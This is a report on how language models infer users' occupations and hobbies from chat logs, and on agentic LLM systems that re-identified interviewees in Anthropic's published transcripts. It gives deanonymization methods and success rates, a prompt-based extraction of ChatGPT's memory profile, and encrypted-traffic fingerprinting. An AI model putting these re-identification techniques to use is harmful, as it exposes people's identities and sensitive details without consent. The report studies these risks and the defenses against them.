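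Even when messages are rewritten locally, the chatbot company still receives whatever the rewriter leaves in. The Reddit profiles that Staab and colleagues rewrote had at most about 700 words each, while a chat log can contain hundreds of messages. A nurse who rewrites one question carefully may leave cues in many others. In the donated ChatGPT histories, users' countries were still easy to infer after a filter checked one message at a time.

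A chatbot that runs entirely on the nurse's computer would let her keep the word "nurse" and the clinical details in her message without sending them to anyone. But models small enough for a laptop generally give weaker answers than the leading ones, which is a serious drawback when she is asking whether to withhold a drug.

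## From a described job to a named person: the Anthropic Interviewer transcripts

A guess that a writer is a chemist fits many people. Re-identification means linking the text to one of them, and several research teams have tried this on the same set of transcripts. Anthropic (2025) published the transcripts on December 4, 2025, to show how people use AI at work. Its Claude model had interviewed 1,250 people by chat for 10 to 15 minutes each: 1,000 from the general workforce, 125 creative professionals and 125 scientists. Anthropic recruited them through crowdworking websites, and all of them agreed to have their transcripts published. It removed some identifying details before publication.

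Claude began the interviews with scientists by asking them to describe a recent research project, from the first idea to the final result. Their answers to its follow-up questions often added details that made the project easier to recognize. In Northeastern University's *Anthropic's 'anonymous' interviews cracked by professor with an LLM*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li observes that people questioned this way gradually reveal a lot and may not realize how much they have shared.

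In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used a language model to pick out the 24 scientists who had discussed published work. A model with web search then looked for publications that fit each description and rated its own confidence. Li had her first matches within a day of the release. The model gave seven matches its top rating, and Li checked these by hand. She accepted six because their methods, results, timeline and other details agreed with the publication. She rejected the seventh because the project's main paper was probably still under review, although the model had found earlier papers by much the same group.

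A matching paper often has several co-authors, any of whom could be the interviewee. But some of the six matches were theses or dissertations, which have one author, so they identified the interviewee. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

Besides discussing their projects, some of the scientists said they doubted their own technical skills, criticized collaborators, or described uses of AI that an employer or a journal might not allow.

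### Nine of 33, or nine of 125

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, attacked the same interviews with their own system. They ran it only on the 33 of the 125 scientists who had talked about past research, and it identified nine of them. They report this result as "at least 9/125" (7%) in the introduction and as 9 out of 33 (27%) in the results section.

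The system named 11 people. In the other 22 cases, the model refused the task or offered no name. Lermen and colleagues compared the 11 people's academic profiles with the transcripts by hand and found contradictions in two, which gives a precision of 9/11, or 82%. With so few cases, the system's true precision could plausibly be between about 52% and 95%.

The participants' names aren't public, so the researchers had no correct answers to check against. A person who fits a transcript in every respect could still be the participant's colleague on the same project. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of their experiment or of Li's. The "at least" in their introduction is therefore too strong, because some of the nine could be wrong, even though they may have missed people among the 92 scientists they didn't try.

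In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 transcripts. On the first pass, their model reported high confidence in 124 cases, but in 60 of them it had only found Anthropic's data set online, and in three it had found a business. Retrying the 60 brought the number of transcripts with a named candidate to 72. They then repeated the search up to four times for each and kept a match only if the same person came up at least three times. This left 42 matches, and a less direct method added one more, for a total of 43 (3.4% of all transcripts).

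Repetition removes lucky guesses, but a model can also make the same mistake every time. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, counted 53 identifiable transcripts (4.2%) in the same data, including cases where the evidence pointed to a small group, such as a paper's authors.

### Anthropic's response

Li wrote to Anthropic the day after the release, suggesting that the company withdraw the transcripts, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again. By her account, Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to remain anonymous. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Anthropic then clarified the data set's description but had taken no further action as of January 8, 2026.

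A spokesperson later told Northeastern University that the participants knew their answers would be public and that Anthropic had attributed none of them to an individual. But the interview script for the general workforce included the assurance that answers "won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic kept this promise in that it published no names, but a participant could reasonably have taken it to mean that nobody would find out who they were.

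For interviews completed since March 23, 2026, Anthropic says it may publish de-identified responses and share data with selected outside researchers or journalists, in line with the choices participants make during the session. *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude users, includes short quotations attributed by occupation and country, for example to a lawyer in Israel. These quotations contain far fewer searchable details than a full transcript.

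### How far a job narrows the search

Information theory measures identifying facts in bits. A fact that is true of a share p of all people carries log₂(1/p) bits, so each bit halves the number of people who fit. Singling out one of the about 8.3 billion people on Earth takes log₂(8.3 billion), or about 33 bits.

If the 71 professions on CHARM's list were equally common and covered everyone, knowing someone's profession would provide log₂(71), or 6.1, bits of information. Knowing their hobby, from the list of 149, would likewise provide 7.2 bits. These are upper limits on the average, because a list provides less information per person when some answers are more common than others. The table adds the two figures as if jobs and hobbies were unrelated.

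| What someone knows about the writer | Bits | People who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8.3 billion |
| Profession | 6.1 | 117 million |
| Profession and hobby | 13.4 | 785,000 |
| A published project with five authors | 30.6 | 5 |
| A thesis with one author | 33 | 1 |

A system that always guessed both the profession and the hobby correctly would therefore still be about 20 bits short of a name. A specific project can supply most of the rest. If the project has five authors, only 2.3 bits are missing, and a remark about supervising the student who ran the experiments could be enough to identify the person. A rare job can also carry far more than 6.1 bits, such as 23 bits if only 1,000 people in the world do it.

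A description can fit exactly one person without revealing who they are. A nurse's account of a night on the ward may be unique, but there is no public index of night shifts to compare it with. Scientists, however, describe their projects in the same specialist terms that appear in the titles and summaries of their papers, so their accounts can be compared with published work.

### Interviews with known answers

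To measure accuracy properly, Wen and Li needed interviews with people whose identities they knew. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where people invite questions about their lives and work. GPT-5.4-mini wrote an interview for each, using facts from web pages the person had linked to, and reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. When 30 people tried to tell 50 of these interviews from 50 real ones, they were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

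The five best of 15 model configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Two of the five used open-weight models, which people can run without a company's safeguards. For the six strongest configurations with web search, 18% to 45% of all suggested names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of the names they were highly confident in.

The figure of roughly 48% is far above the 3.4% for the real transcripts, mainly because of how Wen and Li built the test. Everyone in it had chosen to be public, and the interviews drew on pages that a search engine could find. Wen and Li warn against reading the higher figure as a rate for the general population.

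Three models could also name 15% to 28% of the people without searching the web. This requires a model to have memorized information about a person and to infer their identity from a description of their work.

Wen and Li tested defenses on 143 interviews in which at least one configuration had identified the person. Across 12 configurations, average accuracy was 75.1% on the original text and 62.0% after software had masked names, places and similar terms. After masking, 85.3% of the people were still identified by at least one configuration. Replacing true details with false ones lowered average accuracy to 34.2%, but also makes the interviews less useful for research.

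Instructing models not to identify anyone reduced average accuracy to 21.6%. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld a name under this instruction, the right name had already appeared in its search results.

Rewriting protected identities better than masking on the 53 real transcripts. When Li and colleagues masked names, three attacking models could still identify 26 to 40 of the people. After Staab and colleagues' adversarial anonymization, the models identified 10 to 12. The new method, AURA, finds passages that could identify someone and replaces them with less specific ones. It left zero to seven people identifiable and kept 72% to 76% of the information that the researchers had listed as useful for analysis.

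### Who is most exposed

People in specialized jobs with public output are the easiest to find. In the tests with known answers, Wen and Li's models confidently named 51% of the professors on average, but only 6% of the actors. Wen and Li note that a professor's university, research field and publications are all searchable and together often fit one person, while an actor shares each film credit with a large cast. Some of the gap may come from the interviews, which were about AI at work and covered only a quarter of the known facts about actors, compared with 44% for journalists.

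In the real transcripts, the share of confirmed matches was also higher among scientists than in the other two groups. Only three of the 43 matches were creative professionals, out of 125 in the study, so at most 40 of the 1,000 people in the general workforce (4%) were matched. Shop assistants, drivers and nurses who publish nothing are probably the safest from a stranger who has only the web. An employer also has staff records, and singling out one of 500 employees takes about 9 bits of information, so a job title and a hobby might be enough.

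The risk can also grow after a transcript is published. Li's rejected match could become a firm one once the missing paper appears.

### Accounts, films and search histories

People can be re-identified without an interview about their work. Lermen and colleagues took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They knew which accounts matched because the users had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and they removed those links and other direct identifiers before the test. At a setting where 99% of its matches were correct, their system found 45.1% of the people. An older method, adapted from an attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. Their system would probably find a smaller share of people who try to stay anonymous.

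Hobbies can also help identify people, though a list of particular films can reveal far more about who someone is than a general liking for films. In another test, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in both a general film forum and more specialized ones, and treated each user's posts in the two places as separate accounts. They then tried to match the accounts using only the films each one discussed. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both places, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

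Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, studied search histories that the internet company AOL had released in 2006 without users' names. They excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. A Gemini model with web access proposed identities, and the researchers confirmed 10 of them from public evidence. Because the 40 were promising cases picked from about 1.6 million long histories, this success rate doesn't apply to AOL users in general.

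The model may identify people without being told to look for a name. In a separate test with prepared records, Ko and colleagues gave Claude 4.5 ordinary analysis tasks, and it still linked the anonymous records to the right named person in 16 of 20 cases.

Once a search history is linked to a name, its queries about illness, debt or divorce become information about a known person. The same would be true of a chat log.

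## What chatbot companies infer about their own users

A chatbot company usually knows its users' names because they sign in, whereas an outsider who wants to identify the writer of a transcript has to search for the name. The company also holds each user's whole history, and it can use what it infers immediately, in the next reply or advertisement.

### The profile Simon Willison extracted

On April 10, 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats, at first only for paying subscribers. In May, the software developer Willison (2025) published a summary that ChatGPT had compiled about him in *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*. He got it using a prompt shared by another user, which told ChatGPT to print everything stored under four headings, word for word.

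*What LLMs Know About Their Users*, by the security technologist Schneier, reprinted long passages of the summary. The summary listed the programming languages Willison used and credited him with "strong technical expertise in software development". It placed him in Half Moon Bay, California, and described him as a cook, a cocktail maker and "an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans". Most entries gave the months when he had discussed the subject.

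Willison's job does not appear in the reprinted passages, but anyone who read that he asked about database indexing, subscription billing and cloud storage costs would guess that he wrote software for a living. A commenter on Schneier's post asked ChatGPT what it could infer from his own summary. It correctly concluded that he worked in a highly technical field, but it wrongly described him as having a long attention span. Several dates in his summary were also wrong, one by a year.

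The evidence for Willison's birdwatching was weaker than the evidence for his programming. The summary cited wildlife spotting near his home, pelican jokes and fictional pelican scenarios. Willison said he had other interests too.

A fourth part of the summary covered Willison's use of the service, including his phone's operating system, the local hour and the age of his account (237 weeks). It rated 25% of his last 121 messages as good interactions and 7% as bad. A language model can make up a plausible profile, but it could hardly have guessed the age of his account, so at least this part must have come from OpenAI's records. At the time, Willison used Anthropic's Claude more than ChatGPT.

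Much of his objection was about control over the answers. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) reports that he asked ChatGPT to put his dog in a pelican costume and got a picture that also included a "Half Moon Bay" sign. Commenters on Schneier's post reported in June and July that the prompt for extracting the summary no longer worked.

### Memory in late 2026

OpenAI has since given users an official view of their summaries. *Dreaming*, its 2026 announcement of a new memory system, describes a background process that reviews many conversations and keeps an up-to-date account of the user. The original 2024 feature mostly stored what users told ChatGPT to remember. A sample summary page in the announcement covers a user's work, hobbies, travel interests and community involvement.

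The announcement also makes a reasonable case that memory improves answers. When a diver asks what to buy for an underwater flash, ChatGPT with memory names a part compatible with the diver's camera, instead of giving a general shopping list and leaving the diver to check what fits. In another example, it plans a trip to Singapore around the user's wildlife photography. But OpenAI chose these examples, and its tests measure whether ChatGPT recalls facts, follows preferences and keeps up with changing dates, not how often users would rather it had forgotten something.

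Users can correct the summary, or delete it and turn memory off. They can also choose "Don't mention this again", which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a fact but leaves the original chat in place. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the summary may leave out details that are less relevant or unsuitable. The sources sometimes listed under an answer may not include everything that shaped it.

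A nurse who wants to remove her job completely from ChatGPT's memory has to delete it from the summary and any saved memories, delete every chat and stored file that mentions it, and disconnect any linked app that contains it, such as her email. If she keeps her chats about night shifts and dosages, ChatGPT could presumably infer her job again. OpenAI may use some context for safety in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is off.

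Google's Gemini learns from past chats by default. Woodward (2026) explains in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* that a broader feature, Personal Intelligence, can also connect to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search, but only if the user turns it on. Declining that feature doesn't stop Gemini from learning from chats, which has a separate switch, according to Android Central's *Gemini keeps asking me to turn on Personal Intelligence*. Google warns that even if the user switches Personal Intelligence off in one chat, Gemini can still use that chat to personalize others, and recommends a temporary chat to avoid this.

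Anthropic also turns Claude's memory on by default for individual accounts, while the owners of business accounts decide whether to allow it. Syracuse University's advice to Claude users lists a person's role among the details Claude extracts. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026) reported that since August 2026, users have been able to view, edit and delete Claude's memory by topic, and that Claude doesn't store health, ethnicity, religion or political beliefs unless they opt in. Even if they do, it won't store criminal history, immigration status or government ID numbers, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Neither list includes jobs or hobbies.

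Meta combines chats with information from outside them. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that the company would start using people's activity on other companies' websites and apps to personalize its chatbot's answers. Users can turn off the personalization, but Meta still collects the data.

Fried (2026) reported in *Meta's new motto* in September that Meta plans an option for Muse, its new personal assistant, that would prevent even Meta from seeing a user's data. By default, though, Meta can train its models on conversations with Muse, and some of the new protections don't apply to the Meta AI chatbot in Facebook and Instagram.

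### Advertisements chosen from chats

Since December 16, 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose which ads and posts they see. In Meta's (2025) example, someone who chats with Meta AI about hiking may afterward see ads for hiking boots, friends' posts about trails and recommendations for hiking groups.

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October 21, the ads had reached 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used the service, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The signals in the table come mainly from OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT* and Meta's announcement. Some of the regional limits and default settings come from *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026), which compared the companies' rules in December.

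| | ChatGPT | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Where ads appear | Below answers on the Free and Go plans | On Facebook and Instagram |
| Signals always used | Current chat, general location, language | Typed and spoken chats with the AI |
| Signals used by default, where offered | Past chats, memories, reactions to earlier ads | No separate setting |
| Exclusions | No ads near health, mental health or politics, in temporary chats, or for users identified as under 18 | Religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, race or ethnicity, philosophical beliefs, union membership |
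| User's options | Turn off personalization, pay for a higher plan, or accept lower limits on the free plan | Adjust ad preferences, or keep WhatsApp out of the linked accounts |
| Regional limits | No personalized ads at first in the European Economic Area or Switzerland | Doesn't apply in the EU, UK or South Korea |

Meta's users can't opt out of this use of their chats, iAfrica reported when Meta announced it. ChatGPT's users can limit ad selection to the current conversation, but even one conversation may reveal enough. For example, someone who asks for help with a nursing exam is probably a nursing student.

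Neither company excludes jobs or hobbies, but some jobs reveal something that is excluded. For example, a parish priest's chats about work point to a religion even if Meta never selects ads by religious views.

ChatGPT's ad system uses some of the same tools as the research systems that infer professions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes software that converts a conversation into search queries and embeddings, then looks for ads with similar embeddings. A language model also reads the chat and suggests ads. The system therefore doesn't need to store a label such as "nurse" to match a conversation about nursing with an ad for nursing shoes.

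OpenAI says that advertisers never receive chats, memories or names, only totals such as views and clicks, and that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. Zoltan notes that nobody outside the company can verify the claim about answers. Even with these limits, advertisers can still infer some things about the people who click. If someone reaches an advertiser's website through an ad aimed at conversations about nursing exams, the advertiser can infer that the person probably had such a conversation.

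Advertisers can also put OpenAI's tracking code on their websites, which sends OpenAI information about purchases there. Zoltan reports a test of US telehealth sites in which this code sent OpenAI the full web address of a page about erectile dysfunction.

According to Zoltan, Microsoft shows ads in Copilot based on the current chat and, with personalization on, chat history and other Microsoft data. The Gemini app had no ads as of December 6, 2026, although Google had advertised a job for someone to add them. Anthropic pledged in February to keep Claude free of ads. Meta expects to earn money from Muse through small fees on transactions. Fried points out that this won't give Meta the same data for targeting ads.

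### Estimating a user's age

Inference can also protect users. To avoid showing ads to minors, OpenAI combines the age users give with an estimate based on how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the general topics they discuss. If the system relied only on stated age, a child could get around it by entering a false birth date.

The age estimate can be wrong in either direction. Llama 3.3 was poor at guessing age from the donated ChatGPT histories. OpenAI has an easier task, since it only has to separate minors from adults and can use account data that Llama didn't have. But it depends on the same kind of cue, and an adult who asks for help with school subjects at 4 p.m. could look like a teenager. The ad controls that OpenAI lists let users see and delete the topics used for ads, but don't let them see or correct their estimated age.

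### Labeling a task or labeling a person

Chatbot companies also sort conversations by occupation to study how AI affects work. The label usually describes the task rather than the person. A request for a lesson plan matches a task typical of teachers, whether it comes from a teacher, a parent or a scout leader.

Anthropic introduced Clio in 2024 for this kind of analysis. A Claude model summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries by their embeddings, has a model name each group, and discards groups that contain too few people. Analysts see the groups without reading the conversations.

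Anthropic used Clio for its Economic Index, which matches conversations to the task descriptions in O*NET, a US government database of occupations. In the first report, from February 2025, 37% of conversations matched tasks from computer and mathematical occupations, which employ about 3% of American workers. The task labels alone don't show whether this was because programmers used Claude unusually often, because many other people used it to write code, or both.

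*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and Harvard, used software to classify messages by topic and purpose, but took users' occupations from publicly available employment data. The researchers matched that data to accounts in a secure system that returned results only for groups of at least 100 people. They found that 57% of messages from people in computer-related jobs were about work, compared with 40% for people in nonprofessional jobs.

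The published studies thus don't infer individual users' professions from their chats, but doing so would take only a small technical change. A company could average task labels over one user's conversations, much as PEARL does with word pairs. If 60 of a person's 100 conversations matched nursing tasks, nurse would be an obvious guess. Companies prevent this by choosing to combine results across people before anyone looks at them, and users have to trust the companies to keep doing so.

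### Which inferences users accept

The best evidence on how people react to these profiles comes from Monteiro and colleagues, who also asked their 18 participants how they felt about the 215 conclusions. Participants rated their comfort at an average of 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 5 and reported more curiosity than distress. One compared the tool to a journal that revealed patterns he hadn't noticed in his own chat logs.

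Even so, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.7, for the 23 conclusions that were both intrusive and surprising. It averaged 3.2 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected and 4.8 for the 82 that were neither. People objected more to the tool's ability to draw these conclusions from what they had written than to the conclusions themselves.

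Users judged 166 of the conclusions accurate, but considered 23 of those not useful for the system to know. One person who used ChatGPT mainly for work saw no reason for it to remember anything about family. Another didn't want it to record the subject of unpublished research, which could help someone identify a scientist.

Users also objected when the tool treated a single task as evidence of a lasting trait. It inferred that one participant was interested in acting because they had brainstormed for a class called "acting for business". Class assignments, pasted documents and messages from someone else on a shared account caused similar mistakes. A company could easily make the same mistakes, and users might not notice a wrong hobby in a hidden profile.

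Comfort depended heavily on who would use a conclusion and for what. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 5.

| Use | All conclusions | Interests | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot company, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.11 |
| Advertisers, to show relevant ads | 2.58 | 2.89 | 2.09 |
| Outside tools, to act for the user | 2.34 | 2.61 | 2.03 |

Users rated conclusions about their interests, the category closest to hobbies, the most acceptable of the six kinds, but even these scored below the middle of the scale for advertising. Several users were more willing to share professional information than personal information. They reasoned that they had chosen to deal with the chatbot company but not with advertisers.

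These ratings don't apply directly to ChatGPT's ads. Monteiro and colleagues asked about advertisers using the conclusions, whereas OpenAI says it selects the ads itself and doesn't share what it has learned about users with advertisers. The question combined who would receive the conclusions with how they would be used, so it's unclear whether people would mind less if the chatbot company did the targeting. The 18 participants, all in the United States, were younger and more familiar with AI than the general public. The tool's conclusions may also differ from those in OpenAI's profiles.

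The participants wanted to see which messages had led to a conclusion, and to correct or withdraw wrong conclusions. They wanted to limit who could use accurate ones and to let some of those expire when a task was finished. They also wanted a say before anything went to an outside company, and some wanted to approve each action an outside tool took for them.

ChatGPT gives users some control over what it infers about them. They can correct its summary and see some of the sources behind an answer, and OpenAI's new memory system updates outdated facts. But the ad settings have one switch for past chats and memory together, so a user can't allow ads based on hiking while blocking those based on work. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that with more precise controls, a person with years of chats could face a long series of approval requests. They suggest restricting some categories by default,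 such as relationships, and letting users make exceptions. But users' ratings varied so much within each category that a general rule would block many conclusions they were happy to share.

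## Chat logs in other hands: courts, buyers and the public web

Chat logs don't always stay with the company that recorded them. A court can order the company to hand them over, a buyer can acquire them along with the company, and users can publish a conversation without realizing who might find it. Someone who controls part of a network can learn something about how a person uses AI without reading the conversations. How much these outsiders can infer about a job or a hobby depends on whether anyone redacted the text and whether they have one conversation or the whole history.

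### The New York Times case

In December 2023, the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Other news organizations and a group of authors have made similar claims, and a federal court in New York handles the cases together. To show that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, the newspapers asked to see what it had written to users.

OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused a request from the newspapers suing OpenAI that it preserve everything. But on May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), she ordered the company to keep all the conversation data it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered the Free, Plus,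 Pro and Team plans, but not the versions for large companies and universities.

In June, District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, declined to narrow the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

On September 26, 2025, the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended the company's duty to keep new data. OpenAI still has to keep the data it had already set aside, except for conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. So if someone in Ohio deleted a chat about a job application in June 2025, OpenAI probably still had a copy that autumn. In October 2025,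 OpenAI said it would not turn this data over to anyone "at this time".

A separate dispute concerned older conversations that users had not deleted. The newspapers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and later asked for 120 million. They settled on 20 million, drawn from December 2022 to November 2024. (The court papers call each conversation a "log", whereas a person's chat log contains all of their conversations.)

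OpenAI had offered the 20 million conversations as a pool to search for copied articles. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) cited the newspapers' own estimate that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations relate to their work, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI proposed handing over only the matches and describing the rest with statistics.

On November 7, 2025, Wang granted the newspapers' request for the full sample. She reasoned that the other conversations mattered because OpenAI's defense relies partly on showing that people use ChatGPT for many things unrelated to the plaintiffs' articles. In December she refused to reconsider and ordered OpenAI to give the same conversations to the authors. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that Stein upheld her orders on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized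 ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes Stein's view that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the conversations.

OpenAI had complied by late 2026, according to its *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported in March that Wang had ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. OpenAI's account doesn't mention whether it has delivered those. The two sides were still arguing in the autumn over whether training on the articles was fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission.

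### What the lawyers received

OpenAI ran the 20 million conversations through a redaction procedure and excluded business customers. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample also leaves out temporary and deleted chats. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) names the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants as the people who could see the data, and a court order bars them from making it public. OpenAI says it also restricts copying and printing of material that isn't directly relevant.

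OpenAI's redaction leaves most clues to a person's job in place. OpenAI told the court that its procedure removes names, contact details and numeric identifiers, but isn't designed to remove private information that doesn't directly identify anyone, such as source code, trading strategies and medical details. A conversation about a confidential trading strategy still suggests that the user works in finance.

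OpenAI had a reason to stress these weaknesses in court, where it was trying to stop the handover, but it emphasized to its users that it was scrubbing personal information. The Times told Fox News that "No ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk", saying that OpenAI itself had anonymized the chats and that a protective order covered them (full statement in Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*). Neither side is neutral, and Anderson Kill says it is unclear how thorough the redaction is.

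The best protection against profiling may be that the sample includes few of any one person's conversations. OpenAI keeps tens of billions of conversations, and the sample contains at most about one in 500. A person with 75 conversations, the median in the donated ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Hoque studied, would have at most about a one-in-seven chance of appearing in it. Methods such as PEARL, which add up weak cues over many messages, would have few messages from each person. But a single conversation is enough to profile a user who asks for help with a CV. If the 35% rate that Karnam and colleagues found in their donated histories held here, about 7 million of the sampled conversations would have contained some personal data before redaction.

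The plaintiffs want to find copied text and measure how people use ChatGPT, neither of which requires guessing anyone's profession. OpenAI mainly opposed the disclosure itself, because the users are not parties to the lawsuit and have no chance to object. It also complained of a double standard, because Wang had refused to make the Times hand over its own chats with OpenAI's models.

In another lawsuit, brought by music publishers, Anthropic agreed to produce a sample of five million records of prompts and answers. OpenAI argued that this wasn't a precedent because Anthropic had offered its sample voluntarily and that court had not had to weigh users' privacy.

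### Character.AI's buyer

Character.AI, a service on which people chat with AI companions, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of minors who used it. In November, TechSpot reported that 42 state attorneys general had objected to a possible sale that would include users' chats (*42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*).

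*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that a buyer won the platform in early December with a bid of more than $32 million, which still needed the court's approval. The service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. The accounts of minors who gave a false birth date could still be transferred.

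A service that keeps running has to show returning users their old conversations, so the buyer will presumably receive the chats unredacted and linked to accounts. Unlike the lawyers in New York, the buyer would then have the same complete histories as the previous owner.

Jobs are hard to infer from companion chats, though, because much of what people write to a character is role-play, like the posts on the gaming forums that the CHARM team left out. Hobbies and tastes may be easier, because someone who spends months in a story about sailing ships has shown an interest in them even if every personal detail is made up. People also confide in companions, and those messages could reveal much about their work, health and relationships.

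### Shared conversations on the open web

ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot let users share a conversation through a link that anyone who has it can open. In 2025, people discovered that search engines had indexed many of these pages and web archives had saved copies. Users who had meant to show a chat to a colleague had in effect published it. After a public outcry, the companies began removing the links from search results.

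The largest study of these pages is *Chatbot Confessions*, by Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, published in 2026 in the *Proceedings on Privacy Enhancing Technologies*. In August 2025 they found 123,961 links and collected 102,627 conversations. They kept only what the users had written and replaced details such as email addresses and phone numbers with coded placeholders. They then used a language model with 20 billion parameters, running on their own computer, to look for 44 kinds of private information, from passwords to job titles. The model successfully analyzed 100,342 conversations and found a privacy problem in 8,131 of them, or 8.1%.

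| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations analyzed | 87,035 | 10,736 | 2,571 |
| With a privacy problem | 6,135 | 1,051 | 945 |
| Share | 7.0% | 9.8% | 36.8% |

The high rate for Copilot comes from the smallest group and may reflect what people used it for. Location was the most common category overall, followed by "profile", which covers names, family, education, job titles and employers. Names accounted for 1,492 detections. About a quarter of the problems counted as high or critical risk, such as a health record with a name attached.

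These numbers understate how often people revealed their work. Three privacy experts read 200 of the conversations and marked profile information in 68 of them on average, while the model marked it in 40. The model mostly missed job titles and employers that a reader had to piece together from several remarks. It also flagged location about twice as often as the experts did, because it counted passing mentions of cities. The experts marked profile information far more often than any other category.

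The 8.1% may also be much too low. The model classified 117 of the 200 conversations as harmless, but the experts found a privacy problem in 31 of those. If the model missed problems at the same rate in the whole collection, the true share would be about 31%. This estimate is rough because the experts' sample was not typical (half of its conversations had a problem), but it is close to the 35% of conversations in which Karnam and colleagues found personal data.

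Longer conversations revealed more. Among the 2,036 conversations that the researchers split into parts because of their length, 20% had a privacy problem. In those conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter. Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may grow more trusting as they go on, but note that a task can also require specific details only near its end. For example, a user who wants a cover letter may start with general questions and paste in a work history later.

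The study did not cover uploaded files or the chatbot's replies, but during the manual check the experts found that the shared pages included uploaded CVs and replies that disclosed private facts. In some cases the chatbot had remembered those facts from earlier conversations, so a user who shared a harmless chat about recipes could have published something they told the chatbot weeks before.

Visitors to these pages saw the full, unredacted text. If it included a name and an employer, they didn't need to infer the job or search for the person. Users had chosen to share these chats, so private ones may well contain more. Mollaeefar and colleagues did not publish the conversations and planned to delete them after publication. The links they used no longer work, but they warn that deleting a page or removing it from search results does not remove copies in web archives.

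### Guessing an occupation from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words that pass between a user and a chatbot, but a Wi-Fi operator or internet provider can still see how much data passes and when. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* examined what this reveals about people who use specialized AI agents, such as versions of ChatGPT set up for legal research or image editing. In tests, the paper's system, AgentPrint, could usually recognize which of 50 popular agents had produced a stretch of traffic, with an F1 score of 0.87 averaged over the agents.

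The agents a person uses can reveal a lot about their work. Researchers had a language model assess 12,432 agents, and it judged that merely using the agent pointed to a particular occupation in 3,184 cases and to a broader group of occupations in another 6,817, together 80% of the total. Only 456 revealed anything about the user's health. The researchers left personal interests such as hobbies for later work.

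AgentPrint then had to predict a user's line of work. Its simulated users were based on the 923 occupations in the US government's O\*NET database, but it only had to choose among about a dozen broad categories, such as managers, medical workers and teachers.

| Test group | Where the list of agents came from | Users | Top-3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, all 923 occupations | Language models imagining a working day | 5,538 | 58.9% |
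| Simulated, the 551 occupations where AI is most useful | Language models imagining a working day | 3,306 | 73.9% |
| Real participants | Answers to a survey | 49 | 69.1% |

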